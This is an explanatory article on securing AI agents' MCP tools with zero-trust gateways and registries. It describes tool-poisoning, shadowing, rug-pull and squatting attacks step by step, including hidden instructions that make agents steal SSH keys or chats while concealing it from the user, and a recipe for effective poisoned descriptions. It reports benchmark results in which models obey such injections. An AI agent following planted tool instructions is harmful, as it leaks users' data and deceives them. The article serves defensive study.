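# Zero-trust and gateway architectures for securing AI tools and plugins

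## How AI agents use outside tools, and what zero trust means

Zero-trust and gateway architectures for AI tools are security designs that place checks between an AI agent and the outside programs it uses. An AI agent is a system in which a language model works towards a goal over several steps and chooses its actions along the way. A language model by itself produces only text, so to query a database or send an email it needs a *tool*, a function that other software runs for it. Most agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from Anthropic.

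Zero trust is an approach to computer security, older than AI agents, in which no user, device or program gets access merely because of its network location or a past approval. Security designers have applied it to agents because the user, the company that runs the agent, and whoever wrote the tool are often strangers to each other. Many of the security checks happen in a *gateway*, a proxy between agents and tool servers that inspects each call.

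### From plugins to a common protocol

OpenAI introduced plugins for ChatGPT in March 2023. It explained that a model can write useful instructions, but another process has to follow them. A plugin's developer built a web interface and wrote a manifest, a small file with one description for users and another for the model. In OpenAI's example, a to-do list manager, users saw "Manages your TODOs!" while the model received "An app for managing a user's TODOs". OpenAI also added documentation for each enabled plugin to the text the model read during a conversation. In the OpenAI forum thread *Where is the compact description of your plugin sourced from?*, a developer quoted the company's documentation as calling this message "invisible to end users". OpenAI's own testers found that plugins without safeguards could carry out prompt injection (slipping instructions to the model into material it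 reads) and send fraudulent emails. The company has since retired plugins.

Function calling followed in June 2023. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) announced that developers could describe functions to the model in JSON Schema, a notation for specifying the fields a piece of data must have and their types. If a user asked about the weather in Boston, the model would return a structured request with the name of a weather function and its arguments, and the developer's code would run the function. In MCP, too, the model proposes a call and other software executes it.

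With function calling, the same developer could write the application, the function and its description, so little other than the data had to come from unknown parties. OpenAI warned in the same announcement that untrusted data in a tool's output could contain instructions that cause the model to take unintended actions. It advised developers to use only trusted tools and to ask the user for confirmation before making a purchase, sending an email or posting publicly.

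Connecting an application to many services still meant a lot of repeated work, because every new data source needed its own custom implementation. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (25 November 2024) gave this as the reason for a new standard. Under MCP, a developer writes a server once, and any application that supports the protocol can use it. This also creates a security risk, since the person who writes a tool's description may now have no connection with the person whose agent reads it.

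The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has been adopted quickly. Its maintainers' release announcement of 28 July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026) counted close to half a billion downloads a month across the main software development kits, the libraries programmers use to build MCP software. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put the figure at over 400 million, four times the level at the start of the year, and counted more than 950 servers in Claude's directory. Downloads are a loose measure of adoption, because automated build systems fetch the same library repeatedly. But the US National Security Agency (NSA), in its guidance paper *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), also described MCP as the de facto standard, with products in finance, law and software development. It complained that MCP had spread faster than its security model had developed.

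### One exchange, step by step

MCP involves three kinds of software. The *host* is the AI application, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. The *server* is the program that offers tools, either on the user's own machine or over the internet. The host creates a separate *client* to hold the connection to each server. In the maintainers' walkthrough, Model Context Protocol (2026), Visual Studio Code connects to a remote server from the company Sentry and a local server for files, so it creates two clients.

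The exchange begins when the client sends a `tools/list` request. The server answers with a list of tool definitions. Here is a shortened version of the weather tool in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), with notes on who writes and who uses each field:

```jsonc
{
  // Writer: server developer. The model repeats this name to call the tool.
  "name": "get_weather",

  // Writer: server developer. The model reads this to decide when to call.
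  "description": "Get current weather information for a location",

  // Writer: server developer. Tells the model which arguments to supply.
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "location": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["location"]
  }
}
```

The server's developer wrote all of it. Neither the user nor the maker of the host contributed a word.

The host then merges the tool lists from all its servers into one catalogue for the model. The model receives the definitions as text, in the same *context* (the body of text it works from) as the user's question. If the user asks about the weather in New York, the model matches the question to the description and produces the tool's name with "New York" as the location. The client sends these to the server in a `tools/call` request. The server runs its code and returns the text "72°F, partly cloudy." The host adds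 that text to the conversation, and the model uses it to write an answer or choose its next call.

### What the exchange takes on trust

Servers and clients normally attach a name and version number to their messages, but Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) warns that the sender supplies these details and the protocol does not verify them. Developers should not rely on them for security decisions. A server that uses a well-known company's name may not belong to that company. A remote server's web address and certificate are better evidence of its identity, though they prove only that the operator controls that address.

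A tool's description also has to be taken on trust, because no step in the Model Context Protocol compares it with the tool's code. A "weather" tool could also copy files. The protocol requires clients to treat a tool's annotations, which are optional fields about its behaviour, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, but the host has to work out which servers to trust. Because the model reads descriptions as text, a developer can also hide instructions in one, an attack that researchers call tool poisoning.

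Servers, in turn, must identify who is calling them. MCP includes an authorization framework for connections over HTTP, the standard web protocol, while local servers take credentials from the environment they run in. Authorization is optional. The NSA found that many implementations omit authentication entirely, and that those that include it often don't distinguish between, say, permission to read a record and permission to delete it.

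When a tool returns a result, the client should check it against the output schema, if the server has published one. This check covers only the result's form. It can confirm that a temperature is a number, but a text field can still contain any sentence, including an instruction to the model.

Finally, a tool can change after the user has approved it. MCP can notify clients of changes to the tool list, but the client must subscribe and the server controls when notifications go out. Delivery is "best effort", so the protocol advises clients to request the list at intervals as well. The notification reports a change but does not prompt anyone to approve it. The NSA warned that a harmless, approved service could later gain access to sensitive resources without triggering a review.

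The protocol addresses these risks mainly by giving a person the chance to refuse. Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025) says that hosts must obtain explicit consent before they invoke any tool. It also says that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level", and Model Context Protocol's draft of the July 2026 revision kept that wording. A protocol fixes the format of messages, but it cannot detect whether an application showed the user a prompt or whether the user read it. Enforcement therefore has to come from the software around the protocol.

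### Zero trust

The standard account of zero trust is *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It proposes a replacement for the traditional design, in which organisations defended the edge of their network and gave broad access to anyone who logged in from inside it. An attacker who got past the edge could then move from machine to machine with little resistance. The Jericho Forum publicised the case against relying on network location in 2004, and John Kindervag, then at the research firm Forrester, later coined the term "zero trust".

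Zero trust, as NIST defines it, means making "least privilege per-request access decisions" while assuming that an attacker is already on the network. *Least privilege* means that a user or program receives only the permissions its task requires, such as permission to read a file but not delete it. *Per-request* means that each request is checked, even after a successful login, and that access to one resource does not automatically give access to another.

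NIST is less strict on this second point than its definition suggests. Under one of its seven tenets, access is granted per session, and the trust evaluation may have happened only "sometime recently". The difference between checking each session and checking each request is small for an employee who opens a payroll system twice a day. But an agent may make dozens of calls within a single task, and text it reads halfway through can change its behaviour. Vendors can cite NIST whether their product checks the agent once at the start or on every call, though the two approaches offer quite different protection.

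The architecture also separates access decisions from their enforcement. A *policy decision point* decides whether to allow a request. Its policy engine applies the organisation's rules to the available information about the requester's identity, the state of the device, the time and any reported attacks, and logs the outcome. Its policy administrator carries out the decision, for example by issuing a temporary credential. A *policy enforcement point* sits on the path to the resource and opens, monitors or closes the connection. This separation lets an organisation write its rules in one place and enforce them in many.

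Rose and colleagues use an airport to illustrate the limits of enforcement. Passengers pass through one security checkpoint and then mingle in the boarding area, where everyone is treated as equally safe. NIST calls such an area an implicit trust zone. Because the checkpoint cannot control what happens beyond it, the zone should be as small as possible and the checkpoint as close as possible to whatever needs protection.

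### Hashes, signatures and tokens

Three basic techniques recur in the defences for AI tools.

A *hash* is a short fingerprint computed from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. With a sound hash function, nobody can in practice construct a second text with the same hash as the first. A host that stores the hash of a tool definition can therefore detect any later edit, but it can't use the hash to tell whether the original definition was trustworthy.

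A *digital signature* lets anyone with the signer's public key confirm that the holder of the matching private key signed exactly this data. The signer publishes the public key and keeps the private one. The signature doesn't identify the holder, so somebody has to vouch for whose key it is. A dishonest developer can also put a valid signature on a malicious tool.

An *access token* is a string that a program attaches to its requests to show what it may do. An authorization service issues the token, usually with a list of permissions and an expiry time. Most tokens in MCP are *bearer* tokens, which work for whoever holds them, like a hotel key card. A thief who copies a token can use it until it expires or the issuer cancels it.

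### Zero trust applied to a tool call

In NIST's terms, the agent is the *subject*, the party requesting access, and the tool is the *resource*. Rose and colleagues count applications and other non-human entities as subjects. A gateway between client and server can act as the enforcement point. When a `tools/call` request arrives, the gateway queries a policy engine to determine whether this agent, working for this user, may call this tool with these arguments now. The organisation might permit the weather tool for everyone and restrict an email tool to company addresses.

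| Point in the exchange | What plain MCP leaves to trust | Zero-trust principle | Possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client connects | The server's identity | Authenticate before granting access | Certificate or signature |
| Server lists its tools | The descriptions | Trust no asset inherently | Review before listing |
| Client sends a call | The caller's identity and rights | Decide per request, with least privilege | Token, policy engine and gateway |
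| Result enters the context | The content of the result | Keep re-evaluating ongoing communication | Inspection of the output |
| Server changes a tool | That the tool is still the one the user approved | Monitor the integrity of assets | Comparison of hashes |

Least privilege can also apply before any tool is called. The Model Context Protocol lets a server vary its tool list based on the request's authorization. The server can then leave the tool that deletes records off the list it sends to an agent with read-only credentials, so the model cannot choose that tool by mistake.

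Zero trust fits MCP least well when a tool returns its result. NIST's architecture chiefly protects resources from the subjects that request them, but in MCP a resource can also harm the agent that requests it. Even when an agent has a valid token and calls a permitted tool, the text that comes back may redirect the model. Once past the access checks, that text mixes in the model's context with the user's request, the definitions from every connected server and the results of earlier calls. A gateway can inspect a result before it reaches the model, but to do so it has to judge what the text means, which is much harder than checking whether a token is valid.

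Zero trust is also limited by an organisation's authority. NIST wrote its tenets for work inside an organisation or between partners, and noted that an organisation cannot impose its internal policies on outsiders. A company can control which MCP servers its agents reach and what the agents send, but not how an outsider builds and runs a public server.

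## Attacks through tools and their descriptions

Attackers exploit the parts of plain MCP that rely on trust, chiefly a tool's description, its server's identity and the assumption that a tool won't change after approval. A single attack often exploits more than one of these.

### Tool poisoning

In tool poisoning, an attacker hides instructions in a tool definition. The attacker only needs to control a server the user has connected. The security company Invariant Labs named the attack and, in *MCP Security Notification* (2025), demonstrated it on Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent.

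The demonstration used a tool called `add`, which adds two numbers but also takes a text parameter called `sidenote`. Below a one-line summary, the tool's description instructed the model to read two files on the user's computer and pass their contents as `sidenote`, claiming that the tool would not work otherwise. One file held Cursor's MCP settings, which often include credentials for other servers. The other held a private SSH key, which can give access to remote machines. The description also instructed the model to distract the user by explaining the mathematics of addition, and not to mention the files. When the user asked for a sum, Cursor's agent read the files and put their contents into the call.

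The model saw the tool's whole description, but the user saw only a confirmation box with the tool's name and a simplified view of its arguments. The SSH key did not appear even in the expanded view, so the user approved what looked like simple addition. The developer Simon Willison published a version in which the tool's code also posts the stolen text to an outside web address before returning the answer. A server running on the user's own machine needs a step like this to send the data out.

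A poisoned description can also stay inactive until a trigger appears in the conversation. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) described one that has the model forward the whole conversation to the attacker when the user types a common phrase such as "thank you". The trigger could also be text that looks like a password or a financial identifier, so that the attacker collects only the valuable conversations.

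The success of a poisoned tool description depends a good deal on its wording. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MCPTox*, concluded that an effective one has three parts: a condition that says when to act, the harmful action, and a plausible reason for it. They also took bare commands that an older benchmark had planted in tool results and put them in tool descriptions. On one model, Qwen3-8b with reasoning switched on, these commands succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for three-part descriptions. Their explanation is that a tool result is the newest text in the context, while a description is one of many and needs a condition to make it relevant.

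### Steering an honest server

A poisoned tool can do harm without running. Because all tool definitions share one context, a definition from one server can change how the model uses another server's tools. Invariant Labs calls this *shadowing*.

In its test, Cursor was connected to a legitimate server with an email tool and to a malicious server with another version of `add`. The malicious description claimed that all emails had to go to a particular address "to prevent proxying issues" and that the real recipient would be taken from the message body. The agent then sent every email to the attacker, even when the user had named someone else. The change appeared only in the arguments of the tool call.

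The attacker in this case controls only a tool description. The honest server receives a well-formed request from an authorized client, and the activity log lists only trusted tools. The agent is a confused deputy, a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its legitimate authority. Running the malicious server in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of the computer, would not help because the attack doesn't depend on the server's code.

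### Changes after approval

In a rug pull, the attacker offers a harmless tool, waits for the user to approve it, and then makes it malicious. Reading the original description carefully does not protect the user, because the model later receives a different one.

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) combined a rug pull with shadowing:

1. The user, who already has an honest WhatsApp server connected, adds a second server. It offers a tool called `get_fact_of_the_day`, which promises a random fact. The user approves it.
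2. The second time the server starts, it sends a new description for the same tool. The new text tells the model to address all WhatsApp messages to the attacker's number and to include the user's recent chats, if the agent has already listed them. The client does not announce the change.
3. The user asks the agent to send a message. The model calls the honest server's `send_message` tool with the attacker's number as the recipient and the chat history after the greeting.
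4. Cursor asks for confirmation. The message appears to be just "Hi", because a long run of spaces pushes the rest out of view and the editor hides the scrollbar.

The recipient's number is visible in the box, but a user who relies on a contact list may not notice that it is wrong. The data leaves through WhatsApp, and the attacker's tool never runs. Invariant Labs showed that the attack works but did not measure how often it succeeds.

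Someone with access to an organisation's internal systems can make the same kind of change to a legitimate tool. *Securing GenAI Multi-Agent Systems Against Tool Squatting* (Narajala, Huang and Habler, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a company whose internal server offers a "Data Aggregator". The tool's description says that it aggregates sales data from specified sources, and company policy allows the agents to use it. A disgruntled employee, or an outsider with an employee's account, gains access to the server's descriptions and adds that, for redundancy, the tool also sends a copy of the data to `external_backup_service`, which the attacker runs.

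An agent reads the new description and mistakes the backup for a normal feature. It calls the tool, whose unchanged code collects the sales data and returns it. The agent then sends the data to the outside service in a separate call. The server is genuine and the agent has permission to use the tool, but the company failed to keep a verified copy of the description to compare with the edited one.

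The weakest part of the example is the step from the edited description to the second call. The new sentence describes something the tool does, so a model could reasonably treat the backup as automatic and not make the call. The agent would also need another tool that can reach the outside service. Narajala and colleagues say only that the agent "might" make the call, and suggest that the attacker could also change the tool's code. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that a real attacker would do better with an explicit instruction, such as an order to upload every result before reporting it.

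### False identities and clashing names

Narajala and colleagues define *tool squatting* as the deceptive registration or representation of a tool. They model the term on domain squatting, in which someone registers a web address that should belong to another organisation. The attacker controls a server or a catalogue entry, which shows the user and the model a familiar name and useful features but no proof of who provides the tool.

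In another of their examples, a rogue administrator registers a server called `SecureCodeAnalyzerV2`. Its entry advertises vulnerability scanning with automatic fixes and requests full access to the company's code. The administrator then changes the access policy so that all code-scanning agents may use it. The agents submit code to the server, which inserts backdoors. A search for suspicious instructions would find nothing, because the description contains no hidden command and the agents use the tool as advertised.

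Name collisions are a simpler form of the problem. If two servers both offer a tool called `send_email`, the host's software determines which one the model's call reaches. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) tested this in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* across several agent frameworks, the libraries developers use to build agents. Fourteen of their 45 attack scenarios reused the name of a legitimate tool. One framework, Pydantic AI, refuses to register duplicate names, so those attacks failed before the model read anything. Five others would have crashed or dropped one of the two tools, so the researchers merged the tool lists themselves and kept the malicious version. Their results for those five therefore assume that the malicious tool replaces the legitimate one.

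### One name for different attacks

Most researchers, including Invariant Labs and Wang and colleagues, use "tool poisoning" to mean hidden instructions. In the paper that proposed ETDI, a scheme for signing tool definitions, the same term means a malicious tool posing as a trusted one. "Shadowing" is just as ambiguous. Invariant Labs uses it to mean steering a legitimate tool, whereas Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025), in *Systematization of Knowledge*, use "server shadowing" for servers that mimic trusted ones. Narajala and colleagues classify an edited description as a form of squatting.

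The two attacks need different defences. To stop an impersonator, a host needs proof of who made the tool, such as a digital signature. That proof doesn't stop hidden instructions, because a properly identified developer can also write them, so somebody has to examine the text itself or limit what the agent can do after reading it. A buyer who sees a product advertised as protecting against "tool poisoning" should ask which attack the vendor means.

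In *MCP-38*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) sort 38 threats into five groups by the kind of remedy each needs. They include only threats for which they found evidence of a successful attack, in a laboratory or in practice. Hidden instructions and name collisions belong to a group whose remedy is to check and clean tool definitions. Squatting and rug pulls belong with other failures of identity and supply chain, for which the remedies include signed definitions and mutual authentication.

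Shaikh and Montaruli instead divide attacks into 25 classes by root cause and by where the text enters the exchange. Their scheme covers instructions in parameter descriptions and annotations as well as in the main description. It also separates text the model must decode, such as Base64, from text in invisible characters. This detail is useful to someone building a filter, who has to know every field that can carry an attack.

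### How common poisoned tools are

Estimates of how many public servers contain poisoned tools differ greatly. Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance*, examined 1,899 open-source servers with a general code analyser and an MCP-specific scanner. They reported tool poisoning in 5.5% (about 100 servers) and ordinary vulnerabilities in 7.2%.

Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, found no signs of overt poisoning in an August 2026 snapshot of the official MCP registry. The study scanned the source code of 14,353 servers for patterns such as orders to ignore earlier instructions or conceal actions from the user. From the lack of matches, Kraishan calculated an upper limit of 0.027% for overt poisoning.

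That limit is probably too low. The scanner recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 code repositories that Kraishan fetched, so it had no descriptions to search in the others. With 4,238 as the base, the same formula gives a limit of about 0.09%, still far below 5.5%.

The two studies looked at different collections of servers more than a year apart, but differences between the scanners may explain more of the gap. Kraishan checked 294 of the scanner's findings on other kinds of weakness by hand and judged only 56% of them to be real, with 17% for command injection. Kraishan suggests that differences in scanner calibration may account for some of the disagreement between published figures, including the 7.2% from Hasan and colleagues. The same doubt applies to their 5.5%, which is safer to read as the share of servers with suspicious descriptions than as the share run by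 attackers.

Kraishan's count of zero is also limited, because pattern matching misses disguised instructions. Neither source-code scan can show what a remote server sends to its clients, which may differ from the public code. Poisoning does seem to occur outside laboratories, since Shen and colleagues cite community reports of poisoned descriptions in two other registries, Smithery and Glama.

Rug pulls are even harder to count. Kraishan found that 370 of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version (4.2%) had moved their remote address to a different host while keeping the same name. Most of these were probably routine migrations. But the registry doesn't notify installed clients of such a move, and neither the clients nor the registry can distinguish a migration from a takeover. The registry also doesn't record tool definitions, so it wouldn't show a change like the one in the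 WhatsApp demonstration.

On squatting, Li and Gao (2025) studied registries, hosts and servers together in *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*. According to Kraishan, their study covered 67,057 entries in six registries, focused on naming attacks and metadata, and identified 833 vulnerable servers.

### How often the attacks succeed

Wang and colleagues measured how often models follow poisoned tool descriptions, using 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools. They added a poisoned tool to each server's list, gave the model a harmless request, and recorded which tool calls it produced. They counted an attack as successful when the model called a legitimate tool to carry out the attacker's instruction, but did not measure whether any harm followed. The paper reports 1,348 test cases, although its breakdown by attack type adds up to 1,497.

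Across 20 model settings, the attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average. OpenAI's o1-mini was the most vulnerable, at 72.8%. Attacks that changed one argument of a tool call the user wanted, such as an email's recipient, succeeded more often (46.7%) than those that triggered an unrelated action during a normal task (26.7%). Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in under 3% of cases. Most failed attacks failed because the model ignored the attacker's instruction.

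Shaikh and Montaruli ran a larger test in July 2026, with 18 models, 45 scenarios, and 12 setups made up of 11 frameworks and a direct connection to the models. They planted a secret in a folder and set up a server to record anything that reached the attacker's address. Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of completed runs, but the rate depended heavily on the model:

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
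| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

A "success" here covers several degrees of harm. Of the 2,113 successful runs, 255 delivered the secret to the recording server and another 487 contacted it without the secret. In the rest, the agent issued a harmful call or read a forbidden file, but nothing reached the server. The 255 thefts are a minimum, because in 1,067 runs the agent called a tool on the malicious server that only logged the request, so nothing could have arrived.

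Results from different benchmarks are hard to compare because the attacks, the surrounding tools and the definitions of success all differ. DeepSeek-R1 obeyed 70.9% of the attacks in Wang and colleagues' test and 3.6% in Shaikh and Montaruli's. *When the Manual Lies* (2026) reported a success rate of nearly 100% against GPT-4o, while *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) measured 25.1% for tool poisoning against the same model.

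Benchmark results also differ on whether more capable models are easier to attack. Wang and colleagues found that turning on reasoning raised the attack success rate against Qwen3-32b from 23.7% to 58.5%, and argued that models which follow instructions well also follow malicious ones. *When the Manual Lies* reached a similar conclusion after the five most capable models it tested carried out the attack in over 89% of cases. But both studies tested older models. In Shaikh and Montaruli's results, Anthropic's newest models were much more resistant than its previous generation, while Mistral's newer model was twice as vulnerable as its predecessor. This suggests that safety training matters more than capability.

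*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) tested a related system in which web pages offer tools to agents. It compared two older models with three newer ones, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. With the newer models, attacks that relied on a description's wording became less successful in three of five conditions and stayed level in the other two. Attacks that only required a malicious tool to be present still worked 94% to 100% of the time. Better judgement about text apparently does not fix weaknesses in how tools reach the agent.

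Even the lowest rates call for some caution, because Shaikh and Montaruli built their scenarios from published techniques, which may have been in the models' training data. They cite MCP-ITP, an automated method for writing poisoned descriptions, which reached a rate of 84.2% in its own tests. Recognising an attack does not guarantee safety either, since in four of its ten failed runs Claude Sonnet 5 identified the prompt injection and still made the harmful call.

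The frameworks added almost no protection. None inspected tool descriptions, and attacks succeeded 23% to 26% of the time in nine of the 12 setups. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports about these and related weaknesses to four organisations, all of which declined to treat them as flaws in their own products. The maintainers of the MCP software kit replied that hosts should review tool calls. LangChain, the most downloaded framework in the study, said its library was meant to pass on exactly what servers provide. Microsoft pointed out that the documentation for its AutoGen framework treats MCP servers as trusted, and deepset, which makes the Haystack framework, expects users to vet outside servers before connecting them. In an organisation with hundreds of agents, that vetting should be done through a registry.

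## Tool registries and who may enter them

An organisation that vets outside tools needs to record the results and keep its agents from using tools it hasn't approved. A *registry* is a catalogue of tools or servers whose operator decides what to list. It can replace open discovery, in which users connect any server they find, with controlled admission. Users can find servers through many registries. Li and Gao's *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) drew its sample from a list of 27 MCP registries.

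Admission matters because later checks tend to rely on it having been done correctly. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a classification of MCP defences, points out that once a malicious component is in a registry, the layers below may run it correctly and still produce an unsafe outcome. For example, a gateway could check the agent's token and permissions, log the call, and still forward it to an attacker's tool.

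### A registry that only administrators can change

Narajala and colleagues designed a registry for companies that run many agents of their own. Nothing enters it unless an administrator registers it, and this applies to agents as well as tools. The design has five services:

| Service | What it holds | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Tool Registry | Each tool's description, address, parameters, version, dependencies and owner | Answers searches for approved tools |
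| Agent Registry | Each agent's ID, roles and list of allowed tools | Confirms that a request comes from a known agent |
| Access Control | Policies linking agents or roles to tools | Permits or denies each request for access |
| Credential Management | Links to the company's store of secrets | Issues and revokes temporary credentials |
| Monitoring | Logs of registrations, searches, requests and use | Alerts administrators and feeds other security systems |

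The Agent Registry exists because an access rule needs a verified identity on both sides. A rule that lets analysts' agents use a tool is useless if any program can identify itself as an analyst's agent.

The paper's running example is a tool that summarises long documents. Its path through the registry looks like this:

1. **Submission.** The language-processing team asks to offer the summariser. The company's application security staff review it, or the company uses a two-person review or an automated check. The paper recommends extra checks, such as scanning the code and confirming who owns the tool, but leaves the details to each company.
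2. **Registration.** An administrator enters the tool through an interface that rejects changes from anyone else. The record includes the tool's web address, its version number, the two software libraries it depends on and the team's email address. It also carries a trust score, which rates how risky the tool is.
3. **Policy.** An administrator writes a rule that lets agents with the analyst role, plus one named agent, use the summariser up to 1,000 times a day.
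4. **Discovery.** An analyst's agent logs in with the credential it received at its own registration and searches for tools. The registry returns only the tools that the policies allow this agent to use, so an agent in another department may never learn that the summariser exists.
5. **Use.** The agent requests access. The framework checks the policy and also the agent's own list of allowed tools, and the summariser has to pass both checks. The agent then receives a short-lived credential for the call.
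6. **Removal.** If someone discovers that the tool is compromised, an administrator deactivates its record. The tool disappears from searches and its credentials become invalid.

This process blocks the simplest form of tool squatting. An outsider can still run a server with a familiar name, but can't put it in the catalogue without deceiving an administrator or taking over their account. The registry also provides an approved copy of each description to compare with the one on the server. The company in the "Data Aggregator" example had no such copy. Narajala and colleagues say the framework or the agent can compare the descriptions, but they don't specify when this happens or what follows a mismatch.

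A registry alone cannot stop an agent from connecting to an unlisted server. In NIST's zero-trust terms, the registry informs the policy decision point, and the company still needs an enforcement point on the path to the tools.

Tool removal has a similar gap. The paper describes revocation as immediate, but it lets a tool's server either query the access service or validate the agent's token itself. A server that only validates tokens may keep accepting one until it expires, even after an administrator has removed the tool.

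### The official MCP Registry

By contrast, the official public registry lets anyone with a free GitHub account publish a server, and it checks whether the publisher owns the server's name. The maintainers launched it as a preview in September 2025, and Model Context Protocol Blog (2025) described it as a primary source of truth on which other registries could build.

A server's name starts with an account or domain name written in reverse, and only the holder of that account or domain can publish under it. According to the Model Context Protocol's publishing guide, a developer who logs in through GitHub as "alice" can publish only under `io.github.alice/`, for example as `io.github.alice/weather-server`. The owner of example.com can publish under `com.example/` after proving control of the domain through its DNS records or a file on its website.

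The Model Context Protocol registry stores metadata but no code. Each entry is a small file called `server.json`, which gives the server's name, a description, and instructions for finding and running it. The code is stored in a package registry such as npm or Docker Hub, or runs on a remote server. Someone could therefore publish an entry that points to another person's package. To guard against this, the registry requires an npm package to contain an `mcpName` field that matches the entry's name. Normally, only someone with the right to publish the package can add that field.

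Neither check covers the code or the tool descriptions. Model Context Protocol's documentation leaves security scanning to the package registries and to "downstream aggregators", the marketplaces that copy entries from the official list and add their own ratings or selection. A package scanner looks for malicious or vulnerable code, so it could well pass a tool whose only malicious content is a sentence in its description. Socket, a software security company, quoted the registry maintainer Tadas Antanavicius as saying the project was deferring source code scanning and measures against tool poisoning until after its first version.

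Most moderation happens after publication, when users can report a server and the maintainers can remove it. The maintainers take down illegal content, malware, spam and completely broken servers, but users should "assume minimal-to-no moderation", according to Model Context Protocol's moderation policy.

The size of the registry explains much of this. Kraishan counted 21,643 servers and 72,606 published versions in August 2026, less than a year after the launch. That is an average of more than 200 new versions a day, far more than a small group of volunteers could read. Reviewers would also have to recheck the same servers repeatedly. Among servers whose entries changed, the median first change came on the day of publication.

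The maintainers expect AI applications to get their servers from a marketplace or another registry that has made its own selection, and say applications should not use the official list directly. A user's protection therefore depends on which registry the application's developer chose. UpGuard, a security company, reported about 57 servers in GitHub's own MCP registry, all official. It reported more than 3,500 in Smithery, a marketplace that accepts submissions from the public, and 92% of those were unverified.

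The registry still appears to be in preview in late 2026. Its developers froze the programming interface in October 2025 to prepare for a general release, according to pkg.go.dev's *MCP Registry* (2025). But the November 2026 timeline in Soria Parra and Delimarsky's *Two Years of MCP Builders* (2026) shows the preview and no general release. The registry is also not among the five priority areas in Soria Parra and Delimarsky's *The New MCP Roadmap* (2026). Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* warns that the maintainers may make breaking changes or reset the data before general release.

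### Private registries

Companies can't list their internal tools on the official registry, because it accepts only servers that the public can install or reach. Its maintainers advise them to host a private registry instead. The NSA also recommends auditing servers under the organisation's strictest review rules before registering them for internal use, and running them locally where possible.

The NSA suggests the MCP Registry service for this purpose, but the registry's official software isn't designed for companies to host themselves, and the maintainers don't support those who try. A company can instead build or buy a registry that follows the same published interface, so that AI applications can read it without being modified. The company can then copy selected entries from the public list and add its own.

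JFrog's *Security and Validation* describes one commercial product of this kind. Administrators decide which servers a project may use, and then which tools within each server. A server runs with the permissions of the person who invokes it, so approving one doesn't give anyone access to new data. Before adding a company's own local server, the product checks, among other things, that the server's package exists. This catches a mistyped or missing package but doesn't show what the package does.

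Some large companies have adopted the same general design. InfoQ's *Securing MCP in Production* reports that Pinterest runs separate MCP servers for different areas of its business, with a single registry for all of them and two layers of authorization. Uber presented a combined gateway and registry at a developers' conference in New York in April 2026. Combining the two makes sense because the gateway can refuse calls to any server the registry doesn't list. This stops agents from bypassing the registry, provided that the company also blocks other routes to outside servers.

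### Why a verified name is not enough

A name check establishes who published a server, so the operator can ban a dishonest publisher and a user can tell that two servers come from the same account. But an attacker can pass the check by publishing a poisoned tool under their own name.

Impersonation also remains possible, because the check protects only exact names and people often trust a name that looks similar. An attacker can open a GitHub account or buy a domain that resembles a well-known company's. UpGuard gives the example of a registry with case-sensitive names, where "hubspot" could appear beside the genuine "HubSpot". Shen and colleagues recommend that registries reserve popular names, mark official servers clearly and audit their listings for impostors. They also warn against exempting servers marked as "local" from identity checks, since an attacker can set that label too.

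In May 2026, GCVE's *GHSA-2V5F-5R6W-P67R* (2026) described a flaw in how the official registry's software checked container images, which package a program with everything it needs to run. The software normally checked that a label inside the image matched the entry's name. If Docker Hub refused the lookup because of too many requests, the software skipped the check and accepted the entry. A comment in the code shows this was intentional: "we prioritize UX over strict validation during high traffic".

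An attacker could create that situation by using up the registry's allowance of 100 lookups every six hours, which one person could do in about 33 seconds. The attacker could then publish a server under their own account name that claimed a respected organisation's image as its package. The researcher demonstrated this on a local copy of the software, not the live registry. The maintainers have since fixed the flaw, which they rated as low severity because the attacker couldn't take anyone else's name and users would still download the genuine image. But the error is serious in a zero-trust design, which should refuse a request when it cannot complete a check.

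releasealert.dev's *modelcontextprotocol/registry* lists four other flaws that the maintainers have fixed in the same software. One of them allowed a publishing token obtained for one registry to work at any other that ran the same code with the same settings. This would have mattered most to organisations that had set up their own copies.

### The rogue administrator

Administrator registration protects against more than a name check does, because the administrator can refuse a tool that looks dangerous even if its owner is genuine. It also makes the administrator's account the most valuable target in the system. Narajala and colleagues motivate their design with two attacks, one of which involves a rogue administrator behind a fake code scanner, `SecureCodeAnalyzerV2`. But they write in their list of limitations, "We are assuming we always have a trusted administrator." That assumption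 rules out the attack, and if it fails, the basic design gives the attacker the powers the attack requires.

The paper's partial answer is two-person review, which it mentions as one option among several. If every registration needs a second person's approval, a rogue administrator has to find an accomplice, steal another account or rely on a careless colleague. That is an improvement, but the paper doesn't work out the details, and at least three of them affect whether the review would stop the attack.

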